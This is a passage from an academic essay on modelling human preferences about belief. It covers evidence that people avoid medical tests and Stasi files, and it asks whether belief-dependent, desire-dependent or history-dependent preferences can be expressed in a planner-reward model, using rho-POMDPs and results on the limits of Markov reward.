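They differ when beliefs change in a way that does not follow the evidence. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make the patient completely certain of being healthy. The patient judges the offer while q is still 0.5, but will then act on the new belief and go untreated.

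| What the patient wants | No test | Conclusive test | Hypnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good decisions | −0.15 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Comfort (√q) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Certainty | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

People who want comfort or certainty would accept the hypnotist's offer, and people who want truth or good decisions would refuse it. The last two groups would respond differently to a test with no practical use, since only people who want truth would pay for it. Wanting comfort, certainty or truth for its own sake is a final preference about belief, while wanting information only to decide well is an instrumental one.

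Real people may have all these wishes at once, and much of their behaviour fits more than one. *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, describes the "ostrich effect", in which investors avoid looking at their portfolios when the stock market is down. They may avoid looking because the figures would upset them. But an investor who expected to panic and sell at a bad price would also do well not to look, even if the figures caused no distress.

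### Refusing medical tests

Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation responsible, and everyone with the mutation eventually develops the disease. A blood test for the mutation has been available since 1993. There is no cure, but the result could still help someone decide when to retire or whether to have children.

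Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months for up to ten years, asked how likely they thought they were to carry the mutation, and examined them for signs of the disease without telling them the findings.

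Only about 7 percent of participants took the test during the study, and about 5 percent did so before any signs appeared. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and consultations may double the total. But when participants explained why they had not taken the test, only 20 percent called money an important reason and 8 percent the time it took, while 60 percent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. Canada's national health system removes some drawbacks of testing, including the risk of losing insurance, yet only about 7 percent of Canadians took the test before symptoms appeared, compared with 5 percent of Americans.

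The low rate of testing could still reflect procrastination or some deterrent that the survey didn't measure. The participants' beliefs are stronger evidence. Untested people in whom examiners saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their chance of having the mutation at 52 percent on average, and 11 percent of them said they had no chance. Across the whole sample, as the real risk rose from about 50 to nearly 100 percent, people's estimates rose only from about 40 to just over 50.

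People who were unsure whether they had the mutation also behaved as if they were healthy. They retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not have it, even though half of them or more could expect to become ill. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not.

The patient with feelings of √q does not match this behaviour, because that patient refuses the test but remains honest about the odds. Oster and colleagues instead adapt a model by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in which people who have not taken the test can hold whatever belief suits them but must act on it. If p is the true probability of having the mutation and π the probability the person believes, they choose π to maximise:

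U = δ × (expected utility according to π) + (expected utility according to p)

The first term represents the pleasure or dread of looking ahead, and δ measures how much that matters. The second term represents what actually happens. Taking the test removes the option of choosing π, which is a disadvantage even if the test is free.

Suppose health is worth 1, illness is worth 0, acting wrongly in either case reduces the payoff by 0.5, and δ is 0.4. Someone with p = 0.5 who skips the test will believe they are healthy and live accordingly. They get 0.4 from looking ahead and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 from what happens, for a total of 0.65. With the test they get 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The test is therefore worth only 0.05 to them, so a small cost or inconvenience will put them off. If they did not care about looking ahead, it would be worth 0.25.

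When p rises to 0.8, the test is worth 0.08 in this model, because living as if healthy is now a worse mistake. Without anticipation, the test's value would fall from 0.25 to 0.1, since someone who is probably ill can act as if they are without taking it. Oster and colleagues did find that people with clearer signs were more likely to take the test. A model without anticipation can also produce testing that rises with risk, but only if wrongly acting as if ill is much worse than wrongly acting as if healthy, for example if retiring too early is much worse than retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 people from the general population which was worse, and the answers split evenly.

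The model also needs to cover people who take the test when they already know the answer. Among participants who acknowledged symptoms, 30 percent had taken it, and in another dataset 75 percent of those who first noticed symptoms did so. Proof can help them claim disability benefits, for example, and they no longer have the main reason to avoid the test, which was to protect a comforting belief.

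The disease can affect how well people notice their symptoms, as the title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* suggests. Oster and colleagues considered whether confusion might explain the optimism, but argued that people with mild signs also failed to raise their estimates, and that confusion would not explain why most of the errors were in the same direction. This makes a wish for comfort the more likely explanation for people in the early stages, though that explanation is less convincing for people with advanced symptoms.

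### Paying to avoid a result

Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff tested whether people would give up money to avoid a diagnosis. They offered 194 sexually active young adults blood tests for two forms of the herpes virus, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Is ignorance really bliss?*. Type 1 causes cold sores, while type 2 infects the genitals. KPBS (2014) reports that the students first saw graphic pictures that made clear which type was worse.

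Participants who refused a test gave up $10 and still had blood drawn, so a dislike of needles can't explain the refusals. The published abstract of Ganguly and Tasoff's *Fantasy and Dread* reports that participants were three times as likely to avoid the type 2 test. An earlier announcement by Claremont Graduate University (2014) gave refusal rates of nearly 7 percent for type 1 and nearly 12 percent for type 2, which is less than double. If those percentages refer to all 194 people, there were only about 13 and 23 refusals, too few to estimate the ratio precisely.

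The model with √q implies a difference in this direction. If a worse disease doubles the value of every belief about it, it also doubles the emotional harm of the test. But a person who knows they have genital herpes may feel obliged to tell their partners. Someone could refuse the test to avoid that conversation, even if they would not mind the knowledge itself.

Another of Ganguly and Tasoff's experiments avoids this problem. Participants could pay to learn a lottery's outcome early, although they could do nothing with the information. They were more likely to pay when the prize was larger. This is good evidence of a preference about belief, though it does not show whether people wanted to enjoy looking forward to a prize or to end the suspense. In a third experiment, about a fictional disease, some participants behaved as expected utility theory requires, while others put off the test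 longer when the disease was more severe.

Field studies have also found that some people avoid learning about their health when testing is free. *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, an experiment in China that varied the price of a diabetes test, found that some people declined it even when it was free and took no effort. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton in which about 20 percent of participants did not collect their HIV results, although they would have received money for doing so. Some of these participants may have feared what people who saw them at the clinic would think.

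### Answers people say they do not want

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero wanted to know how common this attitude is outside medicine. Interviewers visited 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, chosen to match each country's population by age, gender, region and size of town. They asked whether people would want to know the answers to ten questions, five of them about death or divorce. These are some of the German results:

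| Question | Would not want to know |
|---|---|
| When will your partner die? | 89.5% |
| When will you die? | 87.7% |
| Will your new marriage end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| How did the football match you recorded end? | 76.9% |
| Is there life after death? | 56.9% |
| Is the sapphire you bought abroad genuine? | 48.6% |
| What sex is your unborn child? | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar. Only about 1 percent of people in either country wanted to know everything.

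Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the answers by anticipated regret. In their theory, a person imagines how learning each possible outcome would change their life compared with not knowing, and chooses according to the largest change. If learning of an early death would be worth −50, an average lifespan 0 and a long life +20, the person prefers not to know, because 50 is larger than 20. Unlike in Caplin and Leahy's model, the choice does not depend on how likely each outcome is. As the theory implies, people who avoided risks in choices about money wanted to know less often, but only by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points.

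The questions do not all measure the same thing. Testing the sapphire would cost 50 euros, and the buyer could not return it, so someone who cared only about money would also decline the test. The football fan wants to know the result, but wants to find out by watching the match. This preference is about how a belief changes over time, so a function of q at a single moment cannot represent it. A newly married person might refuse to hear whether they will divorce because the prediction could damage the marriage.

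The answers to the questions about death are the best evidence of a preference about belief. Knowing the date would help people decide how much to save and how to spend their remaining time, but most said they would not want to know. The choice was hypothetical, though. Oster and colleagues note that more people say they would take a genetic test than actually take one. If the same is true here, the survey understates how many people would refuse, but a question about a date of death is so far from ordinary experience that the comparison may not hold.

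The same survey asked about paternity, a question that people can actually settle. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out in *Uncertainty about paternity* (2024) that DNA tests make it easy for a man to find out whether he is a child's biological father. Theories of ambiguity aversion and evolutionary theory both suggest that men would take the test. In their earlier article, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero had described the paternity answers as similar to the others. But a paternity test can lead to litigation, divorce or disinheritance, and a partner may take the test itself as an accusation. A father who declines one may therefore be protecting his family rather than his belief that the child is his.

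### Unread files

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on millions of people. A law passed in December 1991 allowed those people to read their own files. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) describes a representative survey of 2,317 people who had lived in East Germany and were at least 25 when the Berlin Wall fell. Of the 973 who thought a file on them might exist, only 28 percent had applied to see it.

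To find out why, Hertwig and Ellerbrock surveyed 134 volunteers who had chosen not to apply, and interviewed 22 others at length. The survey offered 15 reasons, and people could choose as many as they liked:

| Reason for not reading the file | Share |
|---|---|
| The information is not relevant | 78.4% |
| A colleague may have been an informant | 58.2% |
| A friend or relative may have been an informant | 54.5% |
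| It might damage my ability to trust | 44.0% |
| The bureaucracy | 40.3% |
| I would learn nothing new | 38.8% |
| The information is not accurate | 29.1% |

The most common reason, that the file was not relevant, fits Good's theorem if taken at face value, since irrelevant information has no value. But of the 105 people who gave this reason, only one gave it alone, and 73 also feared that someone close to them had been an informant. In the interviews, "not relevant" often meant that the file could not change the past. One man who called it irrelevant also said that the knowledge could haunt a person for a lifetime. Another complained about the application forms, then said that he did not want to read who had betrayed him.

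Some of the reasons have nothing to do with what the person wanted to believe. One interviewee refused on principle to ask the reunified German state for permission to see his own file. A woman suspected her sister but feared a family quarrel, and might have been content to know if she could have kept it secret. Other reasons do concern belief. Another woman suspected that the father of her younger daughter had informed on her, but wanted to go on giving him the benefit of the doubt, partly because proof would make her doubt her own judgement of people.

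The interviewees were volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to everyone who left a file unread. They were also explaining a decision they had made years earlier, so some of their reasons may be later justifications. Hertwig and Ellerbrock also noticed that many interviewees seemed never to have considered that the file might clear the person they suspected. Someone whose feelings are given by √q would count that possibility in favour of reading. If these interviewees overlooked it, their refusals reflect a mistake about what the file could tell them as well as a wish not to know.

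## Putting beliefs and desires into the reward function

The patient who refuses a test has a utility that depends on q, the probability they give to being healthy. In the planner-reward model, the reward function R takes a state and an action, and q seems to be neither. Armstrong's believer raises the same difficulty, which leads to an argument that the model cannot represent her:

1. R assigns values to situations in the world outside the person's mind, and to actions in those situations.
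2. The person's beliefs are part of the planner, p.
3. The believer wants, for its own sake, to keep one of her beliefs.
4. Therefore no R can express what she wants.

The third premise needs the words "for its own sake" because, if she wanted to keep her faith only to get into heaven or to stay in her congregation, R could assign value to those outcomes instead. If the argument is sound, a modeller can explain her avoidance of sceptical books only through p, and has to treat it as a mistake.

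### The mind as part of the state

The first premise is false under the model's own definition of a state. A state is a full description of the situation as modelled, and a person's mind is part of the world, so a modeller may include what the person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can contain the whole history up to that moment. Anyone who knew how the believer forms her beliefs could work out from such a history whether she still believed at the end. R could then give a higher value to histories that end with her still believing.

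Armstrong and Mindermann also put a fact about the mind directly into the state. In an appendix on manipulation, they add a variable to each state that is 1 if someone has overridden the person's preferences, for example with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, and 0 otherwise. The variable affects only the person's policy. One of the reward functions they consider gives otherwise identical states different values depending on this variable.

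Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that a modeller can "externalize" hunger by counting it as part of the environment, even though it seems to be inside the agent. R can then give a meal a higher value when the person is hungry. Jeffrey did something similar when he counted the agent as part of nature.

The simplest way to include beliefs in the reward function R is to replace each state s with a pair (s, b), where b is what the person believes. When the walker heads for a café that has closed for the night, the pair is (closed, thinks it is open). R can then depend on s, b, or both. For the believer, R depends only on b and is high whenever she believes that her deity exists. For someone who wanted to believe only if the faith was true, R would also depend on s.

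### Rewards that depend on belief

Researchers who study planning under uncertainty already use beliefs as states. A robot with a poor camera has to act without knowing exactly where it is. The standard model of its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent never sees the state, only observations that depend on it. The agent's belief state b gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and observing o, the agent changes b to b′:

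b′(s′) = P(o, given a and s′) × [sum over states s of T(s′, given s and a) × b(s)] / P(o, given b and a)

The part in square brackets uses the transition function T to carry the old probabilities forward. The factor before it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule for a world that may change between observations. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) uses the well-known result that b contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. A planner can therefore discard the history and treat b as the state.

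In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for acting on a belief is just an average of rewards for states:

ρ(b, a) = sum over states s of b(s) × r(s, a)

This formula is linear in b, so information has value only if it helps with later decisions. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) replaces the formula with a function ρ of b that the designer chooses, and calls the result a ρ-POMDP. In one of the paper's examples, a robot looking for a hidden object can find out where it is without ever seeing it, by searching everywhere else. A reward that depends only on states and actions could not reward the robot for knowing the location. The paper considers putting the whole history in the state, but rejects this because it leads to a "combinatorial explosion". With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are over a million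 possible histories after ten steps.

Araya-López and colleagues also consider the objection that information is always a means to something else and that a well-designed problem should include whatever the information is for. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance. This defends belief-dependent rewards for machines but leaves open whether anyone wants knowledge as an end. Ganguly and Tasoff provide better evidence that people do, since their participants paid to learn the outcome of a lottery early.

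To reward certainty, Araya-López and colleagues use negative entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

ρ(b) = log₂(number of states) + sum over states s of b(s) × log₂ b(s)

With two states, this is 0 when b is evenly divided and 1 when b is certain. Subtracting it from 1 gives a reward for ignorance. The believer, by contrast, wants to hold one particular belief. A simple reward for this is 1 when she gives her deity's existence a probability above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

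| Probability she gives to her deity's existence | Reward for certainty | Reward for ignorance | Reward for keeping the faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The believer's reward must be nonlinear in her degree of belief that the deity exists. If it were proportional to her degree of belief, it would be the same function as an ordinary reward for the deity's existing, and she would be indifferent to free information about whether the deity exists.

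Researchers took longer to find ways of computing good policies for all these rewards. Araya-López and colleagues adapted existing algorithms to convex rewards, the ones that make an agent curious. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, wanted to cover cases such as a device that must learn some facts about a patient while learning little about confidential ones. Their algorithms accept a ρ of any shape, because they simulate many possible sequences of actions and observations and concentrate on the promising ones. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, extended this approach to problems with continuous states, actions and observations. They write the reward as ρ(b, a, b′), so it can depend on the belief before a step as well as the belief after it. Such a reward can represent a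 patient who suffers more from a fall in hope than from low hope that has lasted for years.

A reward for certainty can be harder to recognise than a reward for ignorance. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) compares ρ-POMDPs whose rewards are convex and made up of straight-line pieces with POMDPs in which the agent makes predictions and is rewarded for correct ones. It proves that each kind of problem can be converted into the other. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two states it is in, and 0 for a wrong guess. If it gives the first state probability b, its expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, which is 0.5 at even odds and 1 at certainty. An agent that values certainty in this way makes the same choices about information as one that has to bet on the facts. No bet can reproduce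 a wish for ignorance, because better information never lowers a bet's expected reward.

The modeller also has to decide how much weight to give ρ relative to other rewards. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, observe that designers usually tune this weight by hand for each task. They derive a weight of exactly 1 from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as a single inference problem. Their agent gets a reward equal to the expected fall in entropy, measured in nats (natural-log units). A conclusive test between two equally likely states yields 0.69 nats, so this agent would give up to 0.69 units of other reward for a result it could never use.

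How much the agent values information relative to other rewards depends on how the designer scales those rewards. Doubling them all would not affect an ordinary agent's choices, but it would make this agent care half as much about information relative to everything else it wants. In one of Cooper and Velasquez's test environments, the agent gathered too much information with a weight of 1 and earned more reward with a weight of 0.5. There is no reason to expect people to have a weight of 1, and some would pay to avoid learning the same result.

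### The believer's choice

Suppose R gives the believer 10 for continuing to believe and 2 for learning the truth about the sceptical arguments. (Dividing both by 12 keeps the total within the model's bounds.) She has a sceptical book, and reading it will remove her belief with probability q. If she leaves it alone, she gets 10. If she reads it, she certainly gets the 2, and gets the 10 only if her belief survives:

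2 + 10 × (1 − q) = 12 − 10q

This is more than 10 when q is below 0.2.

| q | Value of reading | Value of not reading | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | read |
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 | read |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 0.3 | 9 | 10 | do not read |

When q is 0.3, a fully rational planner with this R does not read the book. The believer's wish to keep her faith can therefore be part of R, and avoiding the book is not necessarily a mistake.

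But the believer says her deity would protect her from doubt, so by her own account q is 0 and she should read. If she still refuses, either she really expects q to be above 0.2, or her refusal comes from something other than her wish to keep believing, such as a dislike of the arguments or an automatic flinch in p.

The number q also stands for two probabilities. The enlarged transition function contains the actual probability that the book would destroy her faith, while her decision depends on the probability she expects. If the actual probability is 0.3 and she expects 0, she reads the book and gets 9 on average instead of 10. Her mistake is like the walker's mistake about the café, and so far it is still in p. A modeller could move it into the state by treating the book's persuasiveness as another fact she is unsure of, so that b includes her opinion about it.

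Bayes' rule limits what q can be, because someone who updates by it must expect their degree of belief after reading to equal, on average, their degree of belief before. Suppose the believer is 95 percent sure that her deity exists, and loses her faith if she falls to 50 percent or lower. Her doubt is now 0.05, so it must also average 0.05 after reading. Losing her faith would mean a doubt of at least 0.5, so the probability of losing it is at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. This is below 0.2, so she should read the book.

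The same calculation applies to anyone with these values who is more than 90 percent sure. For q to be 0.3, the believer could be at most 85 percent sure. If a person with stronger faith than that avoids the book to keep her faith, she must expect the book to change her mind by some means other than evidence she would treat correctly. For example, she may think she is easily swayed by good prose. A model with pairs (s, b) can represent this because its transition function can change b in any way, but a ρ-POMDP can't, because its b always follows Bayes' rule.

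Pairs also distinguish the patient who loves truth from the one who hates uncertainty. Both have the same reward in a ρ-POMDP, but with a pair, the truth-loving patient's reward can also depend on whether they are actually healthy, so only that patient refuses the hypnotist's offer of certainty.

### Desires as part of the state

The same method works for desires. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change while an AI system is helping them. It adds a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything in the person that affects how they evaluate what happens. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so an action can change what the person wants as well as the world around them.

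They include beliefs and emotions in θ as well as preferences, though they find it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward. Someone who stops wanting a glass of milk after learning that it is sour still likes fresh milk as much as before. Keeping beliefs b separate from θ, so that the state becomes (s, b, θ), preserves the difference between a change of belief and a change of reward.

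Carroll and colleagues define R_θ to evaluate states and actions but not θ itself. To represent a second-order preference, R_θ must also assign a value to the next θ. R in the planner-reward model takes only a state and an action, so the modeller averages this value over the possible next values of θ, weighting each by how likely the action makes it.

Suppose a smoker's θ is now "craving", and that with this θ the smoker gives 3 to a year of smoking, 0 to a year of abstaining, and 8 to being free of the craving next year. The smoker expects to smoke if the craving lasts and to abstain if it goes. A treatment costs 2 units in discomfort and removes the craving with probability r. Without it the smoker gets 3, and with it the smoker gets:

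−2 + 3 × (1 − r) + 8 × r = 1 + 5r

So the smoker should take the treatment if r is above 0.4. If R did not reward being free of the craving, the treatment would be worth only 1 − 3r. The smoker would then refuse it even if it caused no discomfort, because it might stop them from smoking.

Frankfurt's addicts can now also have different reward functions, even though they all take the drug. R gives continued craving a negative value for the unwilling addict, a positive value for the willing addict, and a value of 0 for the wanton.

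This also removes a limit of the model by Everitt and colleagues. In their model, the Russian with an irrevocable document did not care whether he remained a socialist, because going to court and staying away were both worth 0.8. If R includes another 0.1 for remaining a socialist, staying away is worth 0.9 and going to court is still worth 0.8.

Putting θ in the state leaves open which of a person's desires should be used to judge the later years. There is then only one reward function, but, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the modeller still has to choose it. The most obvious choice is to judge each moment by the θ the person has at that moment. For the Russian without a document, this gives the hedonistic answer, which is to go to court. Judging every moment by the θ he starts with gives the realistic answer, which is to stay away, but the state then also has to record his initial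 θ.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice can be written as an ordinary reward function. They start with any rule that scores a whole sequence of states, desires and actions of fixed length. They then put the full history into each state and set the reward to 0 at every step except the last, where it equals the score. The new reward function and the rule have exactly the same best policies. A single R can therefore represent either the hedonistic or the realistic Russian, but the proof gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

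The hedonistic choice also brings back the problem of people who acquire desires that are easy to satisfy. Gershman asks what would stop an agent that chooses its own goals from making every state "infinitely rewarding", and suggests rewarding the agent for doing better than it expected. An agent that found everything equally wonderful would soon expect this and get no further reward from it. Some people may be rewarded in this way, but the believer would be content if next year brought exactly the faith she expects.

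### What moves out of the planner

The drawback of enlarging the state in these ways is that part of the person's reasoning moves into the transition function T. In the original model, T described roads, shops and weather, while p described how the person thinks. When the state includes b, T must also describe how b changes, including how the person reasons from an observation to a new belief. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* states this precisely for agents that follow Bayes' rule: chance affects only which observation comes next, and the step from the old belief to the new one is then fixed.

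Bad reasoning also moves into the transition function. Two equally confident doctoral students might hear the same praise from a lenient adviser. One allows for the leniency and becomes only a little more confident, while the other takes the praise at face value and becomes certain. With b in the state, these students have different transition functions, and their planners may be identical and perfectly rational, even though Armstrong and Mindermann introduced p to represent this kind of difference.

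The observer's task also becomes harder. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment perfectly and has to find only p and R. This is a reasonable simplification when the environment is a town, but when it includes the believer's mind, knowing the environment means knowing how she would respond to every argument she might read. That is a large part of what the observer was trying to find out. The observer also can't see which state she is in, because nobody can see b.

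The planner p must also still represent some of the person's ignorance. When the state is (closed, thinks it is open), a planner that picks the best action for each state will send the walker into the donut store, as if the walker knew that the café was closed. To prevent this, the modeller must limit p to policies that depend on what the walker believes and can see. The modeller could instead drop s and use b alone as the state, as a ρ-POMDP does, but then the model can no longer distinguish a love of truth from a dislike of uncertainty.

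The enlarged state is still legitimate, because every model has to draw a line between the agent and its environment somewhere. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or as an object in the world, depending on what the person is doing. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes the same ambiguity in software, where a programmer can treat a step that processes incoming data as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The optimal value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect from each state, depends on that choice.

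Whether the modeller puts a person's beliefs in the planner p or in the state determines which of her habits count as errors. Suppose the believer is easily swayed by bad arguments and therefore avoids sceptical books. Both models can produce this behaviour, but they explain it differently. If her beliefs are in p, her credulity is a bias, and R contains nothing that would justify avoiding the books. If her beliefs are in the state, she is acting rationally by keeping her unreliable mind away from the books, much as someone with a weak knee keeps off ski slopes.

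## Preferences that a reward function still cannot express

Once the state includes beliefs, desires and history, the reward function R can assign a value to anything that happens in the person's life or mind. The remaining limits arise because the model adds these values up over time and averages them over the possible outcomes. It therefore cannot represent a preference that does not work like a sum or an average, or a preference about something that never happens.

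### Sums of rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function makes every policy in the set better than every policy outside it. A Markov reward depends only on the latest state and action, not on the earlier history.

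Suppose a mother has two sons who both break a rule this week, the elder one first. She wants to treat them alike, and doesn't mind whether she is strict with both or lenient with both. If each choice adds its own reward to her total V, then:

V(strict, strict) + V(lenient, lenient) = V(strict, lenient) + V(lenient, strict)

This holds for any rewards, because both sides contain the same four numbers. So the two fair policies cannot both be better than the two unfair ones. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure, except that the agent should act differently in two states. They also mention an agent that should keep moving in one direction, whichever it is.

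Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. Failures became more common as the policies in a set became less alike.

The mother's problem is easy to solve if the state at her second decision records how she treated the elder son, because R can then give 1 for treating the younger son the same way. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the state unchanged and uses several reward functions, requiring a policy to reach a minimum total on each. For the mother, one function could give +1 for being strict with the elder son and −1 for being strict with the younger, and another could give the opposite. Only the fair policies keep both totals at 0 or above. But using several reward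 functions means giving up the planner-reward model, which has a single R.

### Preferences over whole histories

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories instead of policies. A history is everything the agent observes and does, in order, and a lottery gives each of several histories a probability. They consider four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used as the basis of expected utility theory:

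- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if A is best and C is worst, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

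Anyone who meets these conditions has a utility u(h) for each history h and prefers lotteries with higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change it makes to u. This reward may depend on the entire history so far, so computing it may require remembering all of it.

For a Markov reward, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the person's preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, and that this number is the same for every pair of histories. They prove, and have checked in the proof language Lean, that a preference has a Markov reward r exactly when it meets all five conditions. The utility of a history that begins with t is then:

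u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Suppose γ is always 1, and a coin toss will give someone either a year of faith, worth 6 to her, or a year of doubt, worth 0. She must also see the dentist, which is worth −1, before the year under one of the two outcomes, and she can choose which. If she goes only before faith, her expected utility is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. If she goes only before doubt, it is (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. She is indifferent, as the condition requires, because the visit is equally unpleasant whatever follows it.

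In another version of the example, a hypnotist who tries to strengthen her faith replaces the dentist. The session is also worth −1, but she wants to acquire her faith honestly, so a year of faith after hypnosis is worth only 2.

| Extra step | Only before faith | Only before doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hypnotist | 0.5 | 2.5 |

She is no longer indifferent. The modeller could try setting γ to 1/3 for the hypnotist, since the session reduces the advantage of faith over doubt from 6 to 2. But γ applies to every later preference, so after the session she would also care only a third as much about good dinners and her children's health. No value of γ can represent a session that changes only how much she values her faith.

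### Limits on risk

Some preferences fail the earlier conditions, and even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express them. Suppose the believer wants to read as widely as possible, as long as her chance of losing her faith is at most 5 percent. She prefers a list of three books with a 4 percent risk to a list of ten with an 8 percent risk. Then she learns that a coin toss will decide whether she has time to read at all. The short list now carries a 2 percent risk and the long one 4 percent, so both are acceptable and she prefers the long one.

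The independence axiom rules out this reversal, because the coin adds the same chance of reading nothing to both options. Bowling and colleagues find the same kind of reversal in problems where an agent must maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit.

Carroll and colleagues' method of putting the whole history into the state cannot express the believer's rule. It converts a score for each possible life into a reward, but her 5 percent limit applies to the probabilities of different lives, so scores for individual lives cannot capture it. The modeller can reproduce her behaviour only by putting the limit into the planner, p. The same is true of Buchak's risk-averse monk, who also does not maximise expected utility.

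Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare them to languages. A reward function is like a sentence, and the preference over policies it produces is like the sentence's meaning, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. Abel and Ho rate eight of the eleven goal languages they list as more expressive than Markov reward. One of these eight allows limits like the believer's, and another uses logic to describe the order in which things should happen.

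Markov rewards remain standard partly because they are easy to compute with, since a planner can calculate a long plan's value from the values of shorter ones. Abel and Ho leave open what conditions a goal should meet, and whether researchers should start from rewards or from preferences. They suspect that any account of goals can eventually take the form of a preference relation. If so, the believer's rule is a valid goal that has no reward function.

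### How a belief or desire came about

The woman who dislikes hypnosis can still have a Markov reward if the state records where her faith came from. A single variable may be enough, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann use to mark whether someone has overridden a person's preferences. R can then assign 6 to a year of faith when the variable is 0 and 2 when it is 1.

Armstrong includes this kind of preference among his hard cases for the planner-reward model. People resent being forced or manipulated into a situation they would have accepted if they had reached it naturally. It is hard to decide when the variable should be 1. Armstrong notes that people's views on which manipulation is acceptable change over time and are biased and inconsistent. For example, many people think they are immune to advertising. A woman who would object to hypnosis may see nothing wrong with having gone to Sunday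 school as a child, or may start to object to it once she reads about how children form beliefs. The variable must then record how her faith actually began, and the modeller must decide whether R should use her present view of that origin or the view she would have if she knew more.

In another of Armstrong's cases, people react more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how good they are. R can represent this if the state includes yesterday's level as well as today's. But Abel and Ho describe a problem with simply rewarding improvement. In their example, a runner training for a marathon aims each day to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best policy is to keep improving, slipping back and improving again.

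The same would be true of someone who wanted her faith to grow. Suppose she measures its strength from 0 to 10 and R gives her a point for each point it rises. Growing steadily from 0 to 10 earns 10 points. Reaching 10, falling back to 0 and returning to 10 earns 20, so a rational planner would have her lose her faith and regain it. If she also loses a point for each point it falls, both lives score 10, because the total depends only on where her faith starts and ends. She then no longer has a preference about growth as such. If she instead loses two points for each point it falls, the steady life still scores 10, but the life with a lapse scores 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. This seems closest to what she wants, though it makes her preference mostly an aversion to decline.

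### Situations that never arise

Beth, the sophisticated walker, never reaches the door of the donut store, but she might still wish she were someone who would walk past it. Similarly, a man in a peaceful country might want to be someone who would hide a fugitive from the secret police. If no fugitive ever comes to him, a policy of hiding fugitives and a policy of betraying them lead to the same life, so they get the same total reward.

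Abel and colleagues give a minimal version of this case, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Adding history to the state does not help a reward function distinguish the policies, because both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that people rank policies by the histories they lead to. Miura also excludes them as degenerate, and proves that a reward function with enough dimensions can express every remaining set of deterministic policies.

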